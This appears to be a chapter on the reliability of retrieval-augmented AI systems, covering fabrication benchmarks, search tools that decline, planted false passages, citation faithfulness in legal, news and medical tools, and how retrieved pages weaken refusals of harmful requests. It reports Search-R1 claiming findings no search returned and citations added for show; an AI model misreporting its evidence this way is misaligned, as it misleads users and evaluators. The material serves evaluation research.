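Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a test that needs no judge. A program fills a database with invented leases, sales visits and staff reviews, then uses templates to write documents from it, so every answer is known in advance. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have learned them in training, which makes the test more like questions about a company's private files than a test based on Wikipedia would be.

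Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a larger version of this test on 35 open-weight models. Some questions asked for a fact found in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. With 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, MiniMax M2.1 answered 98.2% of these correctly and the median model 88.3%. Accuracy fell with longer prompts. Qwen3-Coder-480B, for example, dropped from 92.9% at 32,000 tokens to 81.7% at 200,000. So the better models rarely misread a plain fact in a prompt of moderate length, but they do much worse when the fact isn't in the documents.

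### Partial evidence

A customer wants to return a coat bought in the sale. The prompt contains the general 30-day rule and the sentence "Sale goods have a shorter deadline", but not the chunk that gives that deadline. Answering "30 days" would be wrong, and answering "I don't know" would be safe but would leave out useful information. The best reply would say that, according to the handbook, the customer has less than 30 days, and that the exact deadline is missing.

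Most tests only distinguish between answering and abstaining. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, put each question to a model twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a version that they had changed as little as possible to remove the key fact. Since the question stays the same, any change in behaviour comes from the passage. They measured two errors:

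```
over-answering  = P(the model answers, right or wrong | the key fact is missing)
over-abstention = P(the model abstains | the key fact is present)
```

Over-answering was the more common error in 34 of the 39 open-weight models tested. A model that can run with or without written reasoning before its answer counts as two models. The table gives averages over four question sets for some of the models.

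| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning | 32.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Of the twelve Qwen models tested both with and without reasoning, ten over-answered more with reasoning when a fact was missing, often by 20 points or more. Qwen3.5-9B was the only clear exception. Perhaps a model that reasons at length finds more ways to fill in the missing fact, from memory or by inference, but these figures can't establish the cause.

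When facts were missing, 37 of the 39 models over-answered more on questions that need several linked facts than on questions that need one. This fits the coat example. When the prompt contains most of the linked facts, the model has plenty of relevant material to build an answer from, and the gap is easy to miss.

Over-answering includes correct answers. Zhang and colleagues told the model to answer strictly from the passage, so they count an error even when the passage no longer contains the fact and the model answers correctly from internal knowledge. They report these answers separately as "leakage". The 56.6% figure for Qwen3.6-27B is therefore the rate at which it broke this instruction, and its rate of false answers was lower.

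Few models did well at both answering correctly with the evidence and abstaining without it. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning had the best average, doing both for 64.4% of questions. Training shifts the balance between answering and abstaining more easily than it improves overall performance. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on more examples with answers, over-answering rose, while more examples of abstention led models to decline questions they could have answered. If the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the passage.

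### Absent evidence

Suppose the handbook has no page on gift cards, and an employee asks how long they stay valid. The retriever still returns the five closest-matching chunks. One of them covers the 12-month warranty on electrical goods, and the system answers, "Gift cards are valid for 12 months."

RIKER uses trap questions to test whether a model makes up answers that the documents don't contain. Some are about a person or company that appears nowhere in the documents but has a name similar to those that do. Others are about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. Any specific answer is made up, and the fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that get one.

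Being good at finding facts does little to stop a model from making them up. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions. Across the 35 models, the median fabrication rate was about 25%, and only seven models stayed below 10%. Roig tested each model at four temperatures and reported its lowest rate, so these are the models' best results. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A setting above zero gave less fabrication in 53% of the combinations tested, although many developers use zero in the hope of more factual answers.

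Longer prompts usually raised the rate:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 version) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |
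| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.4% | 28.3% | not tested |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at 128,000 and seven fabricated less. Two of the seven changed by only about one percentage point. That may well be noise, since one model's rate differed by 2.4 points between two identical servers. Four of the other five were weak models with high fabrication rates at both lengths. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, lost ten points of overall accuracy at the longer length, so its lower fabrication rate doesn't show that it read better.

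GLM 4.7, a fairly capable model, is the exception that matters in practice. It fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, then more than four times as much at 200,000. Anyone who had tested it only at the two shorter lengths would have expected fabrication to keep falling. GLM 4.6 showed some sign of trouble at 128,000 tokens, but not enough to predict a rate of 70%. It is safest to test a model at the longest prompt length it will get in use.

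An exception in Roig's first study disappeared in the second. In the first, Qwen3-Next-80B fabricated answers 40.9% of the time at 32,000 tokens and only 9.6% at 128,000. But the 32,000-token test had 110 questions, about 11 of them traps, and running each one eight times added no new questions. The second study, in 2026, used more questions and found a slight rise instead, from 7.0% to 8.0%.

These tests put whole documents into the prompt, so they measure only the generator. A RAG module that passes on five short chunks stays far below 32,000 tokens, and Roig's results are a reason to keep its prompts short. The results apply more directly to agents, whose prompts grow with every search.

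### A search tool that can decline

In the gift card example, part of the problem is that the retriever returns its top chunks however bad they are, so the model gets no signal that the search failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested the effect of adding such a signal in *Search Engines Never Say No*.

The researchers used 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they ran a model once with the full index and once after removing every passage that could answer the question, so they knew which runs had no answer in the index. In those runs, the search tool returned either irrelevant passages, as it normally would, or a refusal. The refusal they tested most began, "No reliable results were found for this query", and added that the index might not contain the information. The researchers did not tell the models in advance that the tool could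 decline.

The table shows results, averaged over two question sets, for questions whose answers were missing from the index. In most of the remaining runs, the model answered correctly from memory.

| Model | Abstained, usual tool | Abstained, tool declines | Wrong, usual tool | Wrong, tool declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
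| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

With the usual tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, as the gift card answer did. For the first three models together, the refusal raised abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Most of this change came from the two Qwen models. Haiku's abstention only doubled, and its wrong answers fell by about half.

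Haiku needed more explicit advice. When the refusal also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", Haiku abstained in 81% of cases. Putting a low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect on Haiku or Qwen3-8B, which suggests that irrelevant text influences a model as long as the model can see it.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to the refusal by answering from memory. They were right in 39% of these cases and wrong in about 43%. Nobody had told them to rely on the search alone. But when Chandradevan and colleagues tried the usual tool with an instruction to answer "unknown" unless there was supporting evidence, the two models abstained in only 17% of cases. An employee who asks for a well-known fact may be glad of a remembered answer, but a private handbook is not in any model's memory, so remembered answers about it would be guesses.

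Search-R1 is a 7-billion-parameter model that was rewarded in training for matching the reference answer and never for answering "unknown". After refusals, it searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong runs after a refusal, its written reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. In one run, it wrote "I found out that" after four refusals in a row. An evaluator who read only the model's account of its search would think the answer was supported, which is another reason to save the retrieved passages.

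### The cost of declining wrongly

The researchers in that experiment knew which passages they had removed, so the tool refused only when refusal was justified. Because it never declined an answerable question, its accuracy on those questions was unchanged by design. A real tool has to estimate from its own results whether the search failed.

Chandradevan and colleagues tried several ways of predicting which questions were unanswerable. A small statistical model used the retriever's scores, with a target of wrongly declining at most 5% of answerable questions. It caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other, and Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose only to about 26% in both. A language model that judged each passage caught 61% and 71%, but it also declined 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

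How bad that is depends on how often people ask questions the store can't answer. Half the runs in the experiment used such questions, but with a well-kept handbook the share might be a tenth. Of 1,000 questions, 100 would then be unanswerable, and at the judge's rates for the first set, the tool would correctly decline 61 of them. It would also wrongly decline 28% of the other 900, or 252, so about four in five of the "no reliable results" messages employees saw would be mistakes.

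Qwen3-8B answered only about 32% of the answerable questions in that set correctly, so if the declined questions were typical, those 252 refusals would block about 80 right answers and a larger number of wrong ones. With a more accurate system, each false refusal is more likely to block a right answer.

Whether to accept that cost depends on what a wrong answer does. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −c. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth

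```
p · 1 − (1 − p) · c
```

which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The remembered answers of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were right about 47% of the time, so at those stakes their habit costs almost nothing compared with abstaining. If c is 9, as it might be for the dose of a medicine, the system needs to be 90% sure, and the same habit does serious harm.

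This simple model leaves out what people do after the system declines to answer. An employee can check the handbook themselves if the system shows which pages it searched. But someone who gets too many false refusals may switch to a chatbot that has no access to the handbook. A useful refusal therefore links to the closest passages for the person to check, without adding them to the model's prompt.

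### Evidence that is present but false

A model can also give a false answer by following its passages, if one of them is false. A passage may be out of date or contain a typing error, or an attacker may have planted it.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured how often a false passage makes a model give up a right answer. They first asked each question without documents and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then edited one statement in a passage supporting the right answer so that it supported a false answer of the same type. For a question whose answer is the video game *Tomb Raider*, the edited passage pointed to *Uncharted*. They asked each question again with the edited passage and one of two instructions. The strict instruction tells the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even when they appear mistaken. The soft instruction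 lets the model's own knowledge override documents that conflict with it. On the *Tomb Raider* question, the model answered correctly under the soft instruction but answered *Uncharted* under the strict one.

The misleading rate is the share of the model's right answers that the edited passage replaces with the planned false one:

```
MR = (1 / |K|) · sum over q in K of  1[answer matches the false one and not the true one]
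```

K is the set of questions that the model answered correctly without documents, |K| is their number, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Counting only the questions in K separates errors caused by the passage from errors the model would have made anyway, which an ordinary accuracy score mixes together.

Without documents, GPT-5.6 correctly answered 912 of the 1,000 medical questions in English. The edited passages led it to the false answer on about 195 of those questions under the strict instruction (a misleading rate of 21.4%) and about 89 under the soft one (9.8%).

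The same gap appears on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The figures below are averages over three positions of the answer in the text. Accuracy with sound passages covers all questions, including those the model could not answer on its own.

| System | Misleading rate, strict | Misleading rate, soft | Accuracy with sound passages, strict | Accuracy with sound passages, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
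| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Seven commercial models, average | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average | 37.0% | 24.5% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Four agents trained to search, average | 48.0% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The strict instruction was worse for all fifteen systems, by 10.9 to 13.5 points on average in the three general question sets. This is unsurprising, because the model's own knowledge might have served as a check when it disagreed with the passage, and "use only the documents" rules that out. Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the effect and also found that, on these questions, the strict instruction did not improve accuracy when the passages were sound.

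The agents trained to search were misled most often, even under the soft instruction. One of them, Search-R1, had ignored the search tool's refusals in the previous experiment. This training may teach a model to take an answer from whatever the search returns, but these agents differ from the other systems in too many other ways to be sure.

Several checks support the main result. Annotators read 1,000 of the edited passages and found that 88.1% met every standard, including fluent text and clear support for the false answer. Among the passages that met every standard, the gap between the instructions was slightly larger. Two rewordings of each instruction, tried on two models, gave gaps of 7.8 to 11.6 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the strict instruction helps two eight-billion-parameter models correct their own mistakes when the passage is sound. They found no clear improvement,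 while losses of right answers to false passages rose by 14.0 and 9.7 points.

### Whether "use only the documents" is still right

People who build RAG systems can argue that they use retrieval for facts the model doesn't know, such as a client's contract or a rule that changed last week, and that the model should trust the documents for those facts.

The reply is sound for private facts, and *RAG-Stress* does not contradict it. If a model could not know the shop's refund deadline, the question is not in K and the misleading rate does not count it. Suppose someone typed "3 days" in the handbook instead of "30". The system answers "3 days" under the strict instruction. Under the soft one, it might answer "30 days" because many shops have that rule, and be right by luck. But the soft instruction would also let it replace a correct but unusual deadline of 45 days with the more common 30.

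Suppose a model learned in training that a tax rate is 19%, and the retrieved page gives 21%. Either the rate has changed or the page is wrong, and the model can't tell which unless the page offers some clue, such as a date. A model that sticks to its memory will reject false pages, but it will also reject true pages that are newer than its training, so a low misleading rate is not always good. *RAG-Stress* tests only questions where the model's memory is right, which is the situation most favourable to the soft instruction.

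In one question set, Zhang and colleagues used passages with changed facts that supported an answer contrary to what models have learned. They told models to answer from the passage alone, much as a builder would for recent facts. With the original facts, Gemma-4-31B both gave the passage's answer and abstained when the key fact was missing for 70.7% of questions, compared with only 34.8% with the changed facts. Its decisions about when to answer were almost as good as before, so most of the loss came from answers that did not match the passage. The changed facts were false, but a true recent change would look much the same to the model, so it can still give outdated answers from memory when clearly told to follow the text.

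The balance also depends on how often documents are wrong. If 2% of the pages in a store are false, and the strict instruction causes 12 more false answers per 100 questions that retrieve such a page, it adds 0.24 false answers per 100 questions overall. The soft instruction would add about as many if it led the model to override a true page with a wrong memory in about one case in 400. For stable general knowledge that may never happen, and Zhou and colleagues found no sign of it in their accuracy figures. For tax rates, prices and staff lists, it could easily happen far more often.

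The better policy therefore depends on the question. A system that answers from company files should keep the strict instruction, but its owners should then remove old editions and check figures, because nothing later in the pipeline will catch a false page. A system that searches the open web for well-established facts has more reason to let the model dispute what it retrieves.

A middle option is for the model to answer from the document and report any conflict with what it knows. For the mistyped handbook, it would answer, "The handbook lists 3 days, which is unusually short, so please check it with a manager." Zhou and colleagues compared only the strict and soft instructions, so their results don't show how often a model would notice the error or how many correct pages it would question. A team could measure both by editing a few dozen of its own pages, as Zhou and colleagues did, and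 counting the warnings on the edited and unedited versions.

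## Citations that do not support the sentence

An employee who doubts an answer can open the page it cites, but this only helps if the page supports the sentence. A working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, lists existence as one of three things a reader needs to know about a source, along with whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

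In the handbook case, a correct answer of "30 days" could link to the page on travel expenses, and a reader would have to open the link to notice the mismatch. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### How citations get into an answer

The model usually writes its citations along with the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) also describes designs in which the model finishes the answer first and the software then searches for documents that match its statements. Some systems run this search even when the model was already given passages, and the search may return different ones.

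Citations added after the model has written an answer can't show where the answer came from. They can still be useful if the search finds a page that proves the sentence. But a search for matching text tends to return something even when the sentence is false, and the software cites the closest match unless it also checks that the page supports the sentence.

### Citation recall and citation precision

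Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it:

```
citation recall    = sentences fully supported by their citations / all sentences
citation precision = citations that contribute support / all citations
```

Suppose the retriever returns three handbook passages: the 30-day returns rule (A), the rule that sale goods get no refund after 7 days (B), and the deadline for travel expenses (C). The system writes four sentences.

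| Sentence | Cites | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can return goods within 30 days of delivery. | A, C | Yes | A |
| They get the full price back, but sale goods get no refund after 7 days. | A, B | Yes | A, B |
| The shop also refunds postage. | A | No | None |
| The money arrives within five working days. | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations contribute, so precision is 60%.

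Either number is easy to improve if the other is allowed to fall. If the system kept only the citation of A after the first sentence, precision would rise to 100% but recall would fall to 25%. If it cited all three passages after every sentence, recall would stay at 50%, because no passage mentions postage or payment times, and precision would fall to 3/12, or 25%.

Recall is also stricter than faithfulness, which compares each claim with everything the retriever returned. If the first sentence cited only C, recall would drop, but faithfulness would not change because A would still be in the prompt. A reader who followed the link would find nothing about customers.

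Neither measure accounts for which facts matter most. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, but none on "three months", the fact the user asked for. Citations on details repeated from the question can raise an average score without helping anyone check the answer.

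### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause it. This is stricter than the usual sense of "faithful", which requires only support.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model has learned from training that the answer is Berlin, and one of its retrieved passages also gives that answer. If the model cites that passage, the citation is correct, but the model may have answered from training and then searched for a matching passage, which they call post-rationalisation. Such a model might equally cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

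When a citation is correct, a reader who opens it can see the proof on the page, so it makes little difference whether the model used that page. It matters more to a reader who doesn't open the citation and assumes the claim came from that page.

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained for RAG. They gave it real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each and saved the answers. They then took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. The phrase alone does not support the answer, so if the model cited the altered document for it, the model was probably matching words.

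The new answer repeated the earlier statement in 63% to 70% of cases, which made a comparison possible. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The 12% is the clearest evidence, because a random document gives the phrase no useful context. The higher figures are harder to interpret, because adding "Emperor penguin" to a passage that already discusses the size of penguins may produce text that does seem to support the claim. The test also can't establish that the answer came from memory, since the model could have used the original source and matched words only when placing the citation. The 57% doesn't measure the rate of bad citations in ordinary use, where nobody adds stray phrases to documents. Wallat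 and colleagues tested only a compressed version of one model, and they call for tests on others.

A more direct test, which they propose but did not run, is to change the relevant fact in the cited document and see whether the answer changes.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers need citations they can rely on in court, and vendors have sold RAG products by promising them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Of their 202 questions, 80 were on general legal research, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select only those that produced bad answers.

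People with legal expertise first judged whether each answer was correct. For correct answers, they also judged the citations:

- A grounded answer cites relevant legal documents that support its key claims.
- An ungrounded answer gives no citation for them.
- A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support them or does not apply.

In one example of misgrounding, the researchers pair a true statement, that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted false and misgrounded answers as hallucinated, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

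To check the labels, a fourth person labelled 48 of the answers using only the written definitions, and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). These figures measure agreement on whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, so they don't measure agreement on misgrounding in particular.

The last column of the table below leaves out incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
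|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer usable answers than Lexis+ AI, though the two seem equally safe if one counts hallucinations over all questions. Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval.

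The hallucinated group also includes answers that were simply false, so these figures are not rates of bad citations. They also don't estimate errors in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test the vendors' claims.

In one failed answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real and discusses that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court's ruling struck the law down. To find the error, a reader had to open the decision and read past the description of the law to the ruling. An automatic check that compared the answer only with the passage describing the law would probably have missed the error.

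Westlaw made a similar mistake with *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game *Second Life*. The answer said the court had recognised players' intellectual property, but in the source passage the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw sometimes make claims based on overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software adds citations in a second pass and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, the claims stay in the answer without the links that would give the reader the quickest way to find the problem.

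The products also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where errors in reasoning contributed to 61%. Better retrieval would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more.

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a second version after the tests, it said that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This promise is defensible only if it means that each link opens a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* after every question.

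Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results. The researchers therefore tested that product from 23 to 27 May 2024, after testing the others between 22 March and 22 April. The results do not cover the second version of Lexis+ AI or any later product.

### News answers from AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger evaluation, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches by news audiences and were not chosen for difficulty. In total, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

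The journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context. Accuracy issues were significant if the errors could materially mislead a reader. Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had a significant sourcing issue.

| Assistant | Answers | Significant sourcing issues | Significant issues with general accuracy |
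|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 160 (24%) | 135 (20%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 104 (15%) | 124 (18%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 483 (72%) | 94 (14%) |
| Perplexity | 681 | 101 (15%) | 111 (16%) |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest answers with significant issues of general accuracy, so accurate answers don't always come with good citations. If we also count errors in direct quotes, which the journalists rated separately, the rate of significant accuracy issues is between 18% and 22% for all four assistants. Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing issues, and without it the overall rate of those issues falls from 31% to 18%.

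The sourcing figures include answers with no direct link, as well as those with links that fail to support a sentence. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster while linking to a different source. The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Ordinary users rarely add such a request, so the rate might be lower for them. But the other assistants received the same request, and none of them made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

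Citing a good news source gave little protection against errors. Of the 464 answers with significant general accuracy issues, 288 (62%) misreported material from the broadcaster they cited.

Perplexity gave one failed answer when the BBC asked it why refuse collectors in Birmingham went on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted the head of the Unite union as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the linked BBC article, she complains of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The answer also quoted a council spokesperson, but the quote was not in the cited article and the BBC could not find it anywhere else. A reader had to open the two articles and look for the exact words to find both faults. A check for meaning alone might have passed the union quote, since the altered version makes roughly the same complaint.

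Some links seemed to be there mainly for show, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle called them "ceremonial citations". Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three in its answer. The others included an article on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak in 2012. A long list of sources can make an answer look well researched, but citation precision would leave out these extra links if it counted only citations attached to sentences.

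The EBU's account of its method doesn't include a figure for agreement between journalists. Teams at each broadcaster checked the significant issues their journalists had reported, and a central team checked the data again. These checks should have removed many false alarms, but they were less likely to find problems journalists had missed. The journalists also worked for publishers with an interest in how AI companies use their articles. Hiding the assistants' names helps keep the comparison between assistants fair, but it doesn't remove a general tendency to be strict.

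The broadcasters collected the answers from the free versions between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used 2.5 Flash, while the models for Copilot and Perplexity were not specified. Free ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5 by October 2025, so the table is a poor guide to current products.

The BBC had run a similar test with answers from December 2024, in which almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Significant sourcing issues stayed at about 47% for Gemini but fell to between 10% and 15% for the other three. The questions and some of the product versions had changed, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

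The EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The same article reports that 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news.

### Medical answers

The same fault appears in medicine. SourceCheckup tested whether the sources cited in medical answers supported the statements attached to them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in this evaluation, a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even when the models used retrieval.

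In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, a urological condition, two reviewers opened every citation and separately recorded whether the link led to the named source and whether the page contained the cited information. A link can lead to the wrong page and still support the claim. An automatic check of the linked page alone would pass such a citation, but a patient who looked up the named source elsewhere might not find the information.

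Even a source that supports the claim may be too old to rely on. In the EBU evaluation, the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, and Copilot said in its answer that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". The link led to a real BBC article from 2006. A reader had to open the article and check its date to discover the fault. The article may well have supported the sentence when the BBC published it, but the answer would have badly misled someone deciding what to do about bird flu in 2025.

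### Making citations easier to check

Each of these failed answers took a person time to check, and lawyers who verify every citation by hand may lose much of the time the tool was meant to save. One remedy is to show the cited passage next to each claim, so that the reader doesn't have to search a whole page for it. In the handbook answer, the reader would then see that the rule cited for the sentence about postage doesn't mention postage.

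Software can also check claims before the reader sees them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking each claim in a long medical answer separately, tracing it to its source and correcting it where necessary. Direct quotes are easier to check, since a program can search the cited page for the exact words. Such a search would have caught both faulty Birmingham quotes described above.

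Checks of this kind would not have caught the Missouri or bird flu answers if they only looked for matching text. Catching those answers requires information about the source itself, such as its date or whether a court has overruled it. A system can store this information with each chunk, give it to the model and display it beside the link. For an overruled case, showing the citation with a warning is safer than hiding it, because a reader who sees the warning knows to question the sentence too.

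## Harmful answers drawn from harmless documents

A system can cite its sources correctly in an answer it should have refused to give. For example, an employee might ask how to backdate a receipt, and the retriever might find a handbook page for managers on recognising altered receipts. The page is harmless, but a model could turn its list of warning signs into a list of mistakes to avoid. Several experiments have found that models refuse fewer harmful requests when a relevant page is in the prompt, though their results differ on what the page has to contain.

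### Harmful questions with Wikipedia passages

An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions from nine public test sets to eleven models, with and without retrieval. The questions covered 16 categories of risk, such as malware, fraud and political campaigning. For each question, they used BM25 to retrieve five passages from about 20 million in English Wikipedia, and instructed the model to use only those. They used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, to judge the answers.

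Adding documents raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe from 0.3% to 9.2%. The unsafe answers also spread from seven categories to all 16. Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe with documents. The results were nearly the same when the prompt also allowed the model to use its own knowledge.

To check whether the harmful answers simply came from Wikipedia, the researchers had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B read the passages, then reviewed by hand those that both flagged. They counted a set of five passages as harmful if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question, and found that 94.7% of the sets were harmless. Most of the harmful sets were about malware. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers with harmless and harmful sets.

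| Model | No documents | Harmless passages | Harmful passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful passages made an unsafe answer much more likely for every model. But harmless sets were so much more common that most of the unsafe answers followed them. For Llama-3-8B, Bayes' rule gives the share:

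```
P(harmless set | unsafe answer)
    = 0.947 · 0.079 / (0.947 · 0.079 + 0.053 · 0.315)
    = 0.0748 / 0.0915
    = 0.82
```

About 5,296 questions came with a harmless set, and 418 of those led to an unsafe answer. The other 296 questions led to 93 unsafe answers. Removing every harmful passage from the store would lower the overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming those 296 questions then led to unsafe answers at the same rate as the rest.

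This calculation depends on the labels, which probably missed some harmful sets because a passage counted as harmful only if both judges flagged it. If the missed sets led to unsafe answers as often as the ones the judges found, and truly harmless sets had no effect, the judges would have to have missed harmful passages in about 23% of all sets to explain the whole rise. That is more than four times as many sets as they found, which seems unlikely, although missed passages could account for part of the rise.

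Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to only about 1% of the questions with retrieval, so the effect was not inevitable. Zephyr-7B was already largely unsafe without retrieval, because its makers had removed the safety training. Gemma-7B looks safe in the table, but it used the passages poorly and might have been less safe if it had read them better. On harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, it answered only 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often stating that the passages did not contain the answer. Llama-3-8B answered 65.2% correctly and declined 1.1%.

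Whether an answer in some categories is harmful also depends on who is asking. The test counts unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice as harms, but An and colleagues point out that answering legal questions may be acceptable for a system whose document store consists of statutes.

### Repurposed facts and added knowledge

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed harmless passages. They found that the model put harmless facts to harmful use or added harmful material from its parametric knowledge, and often did both in the same answer.

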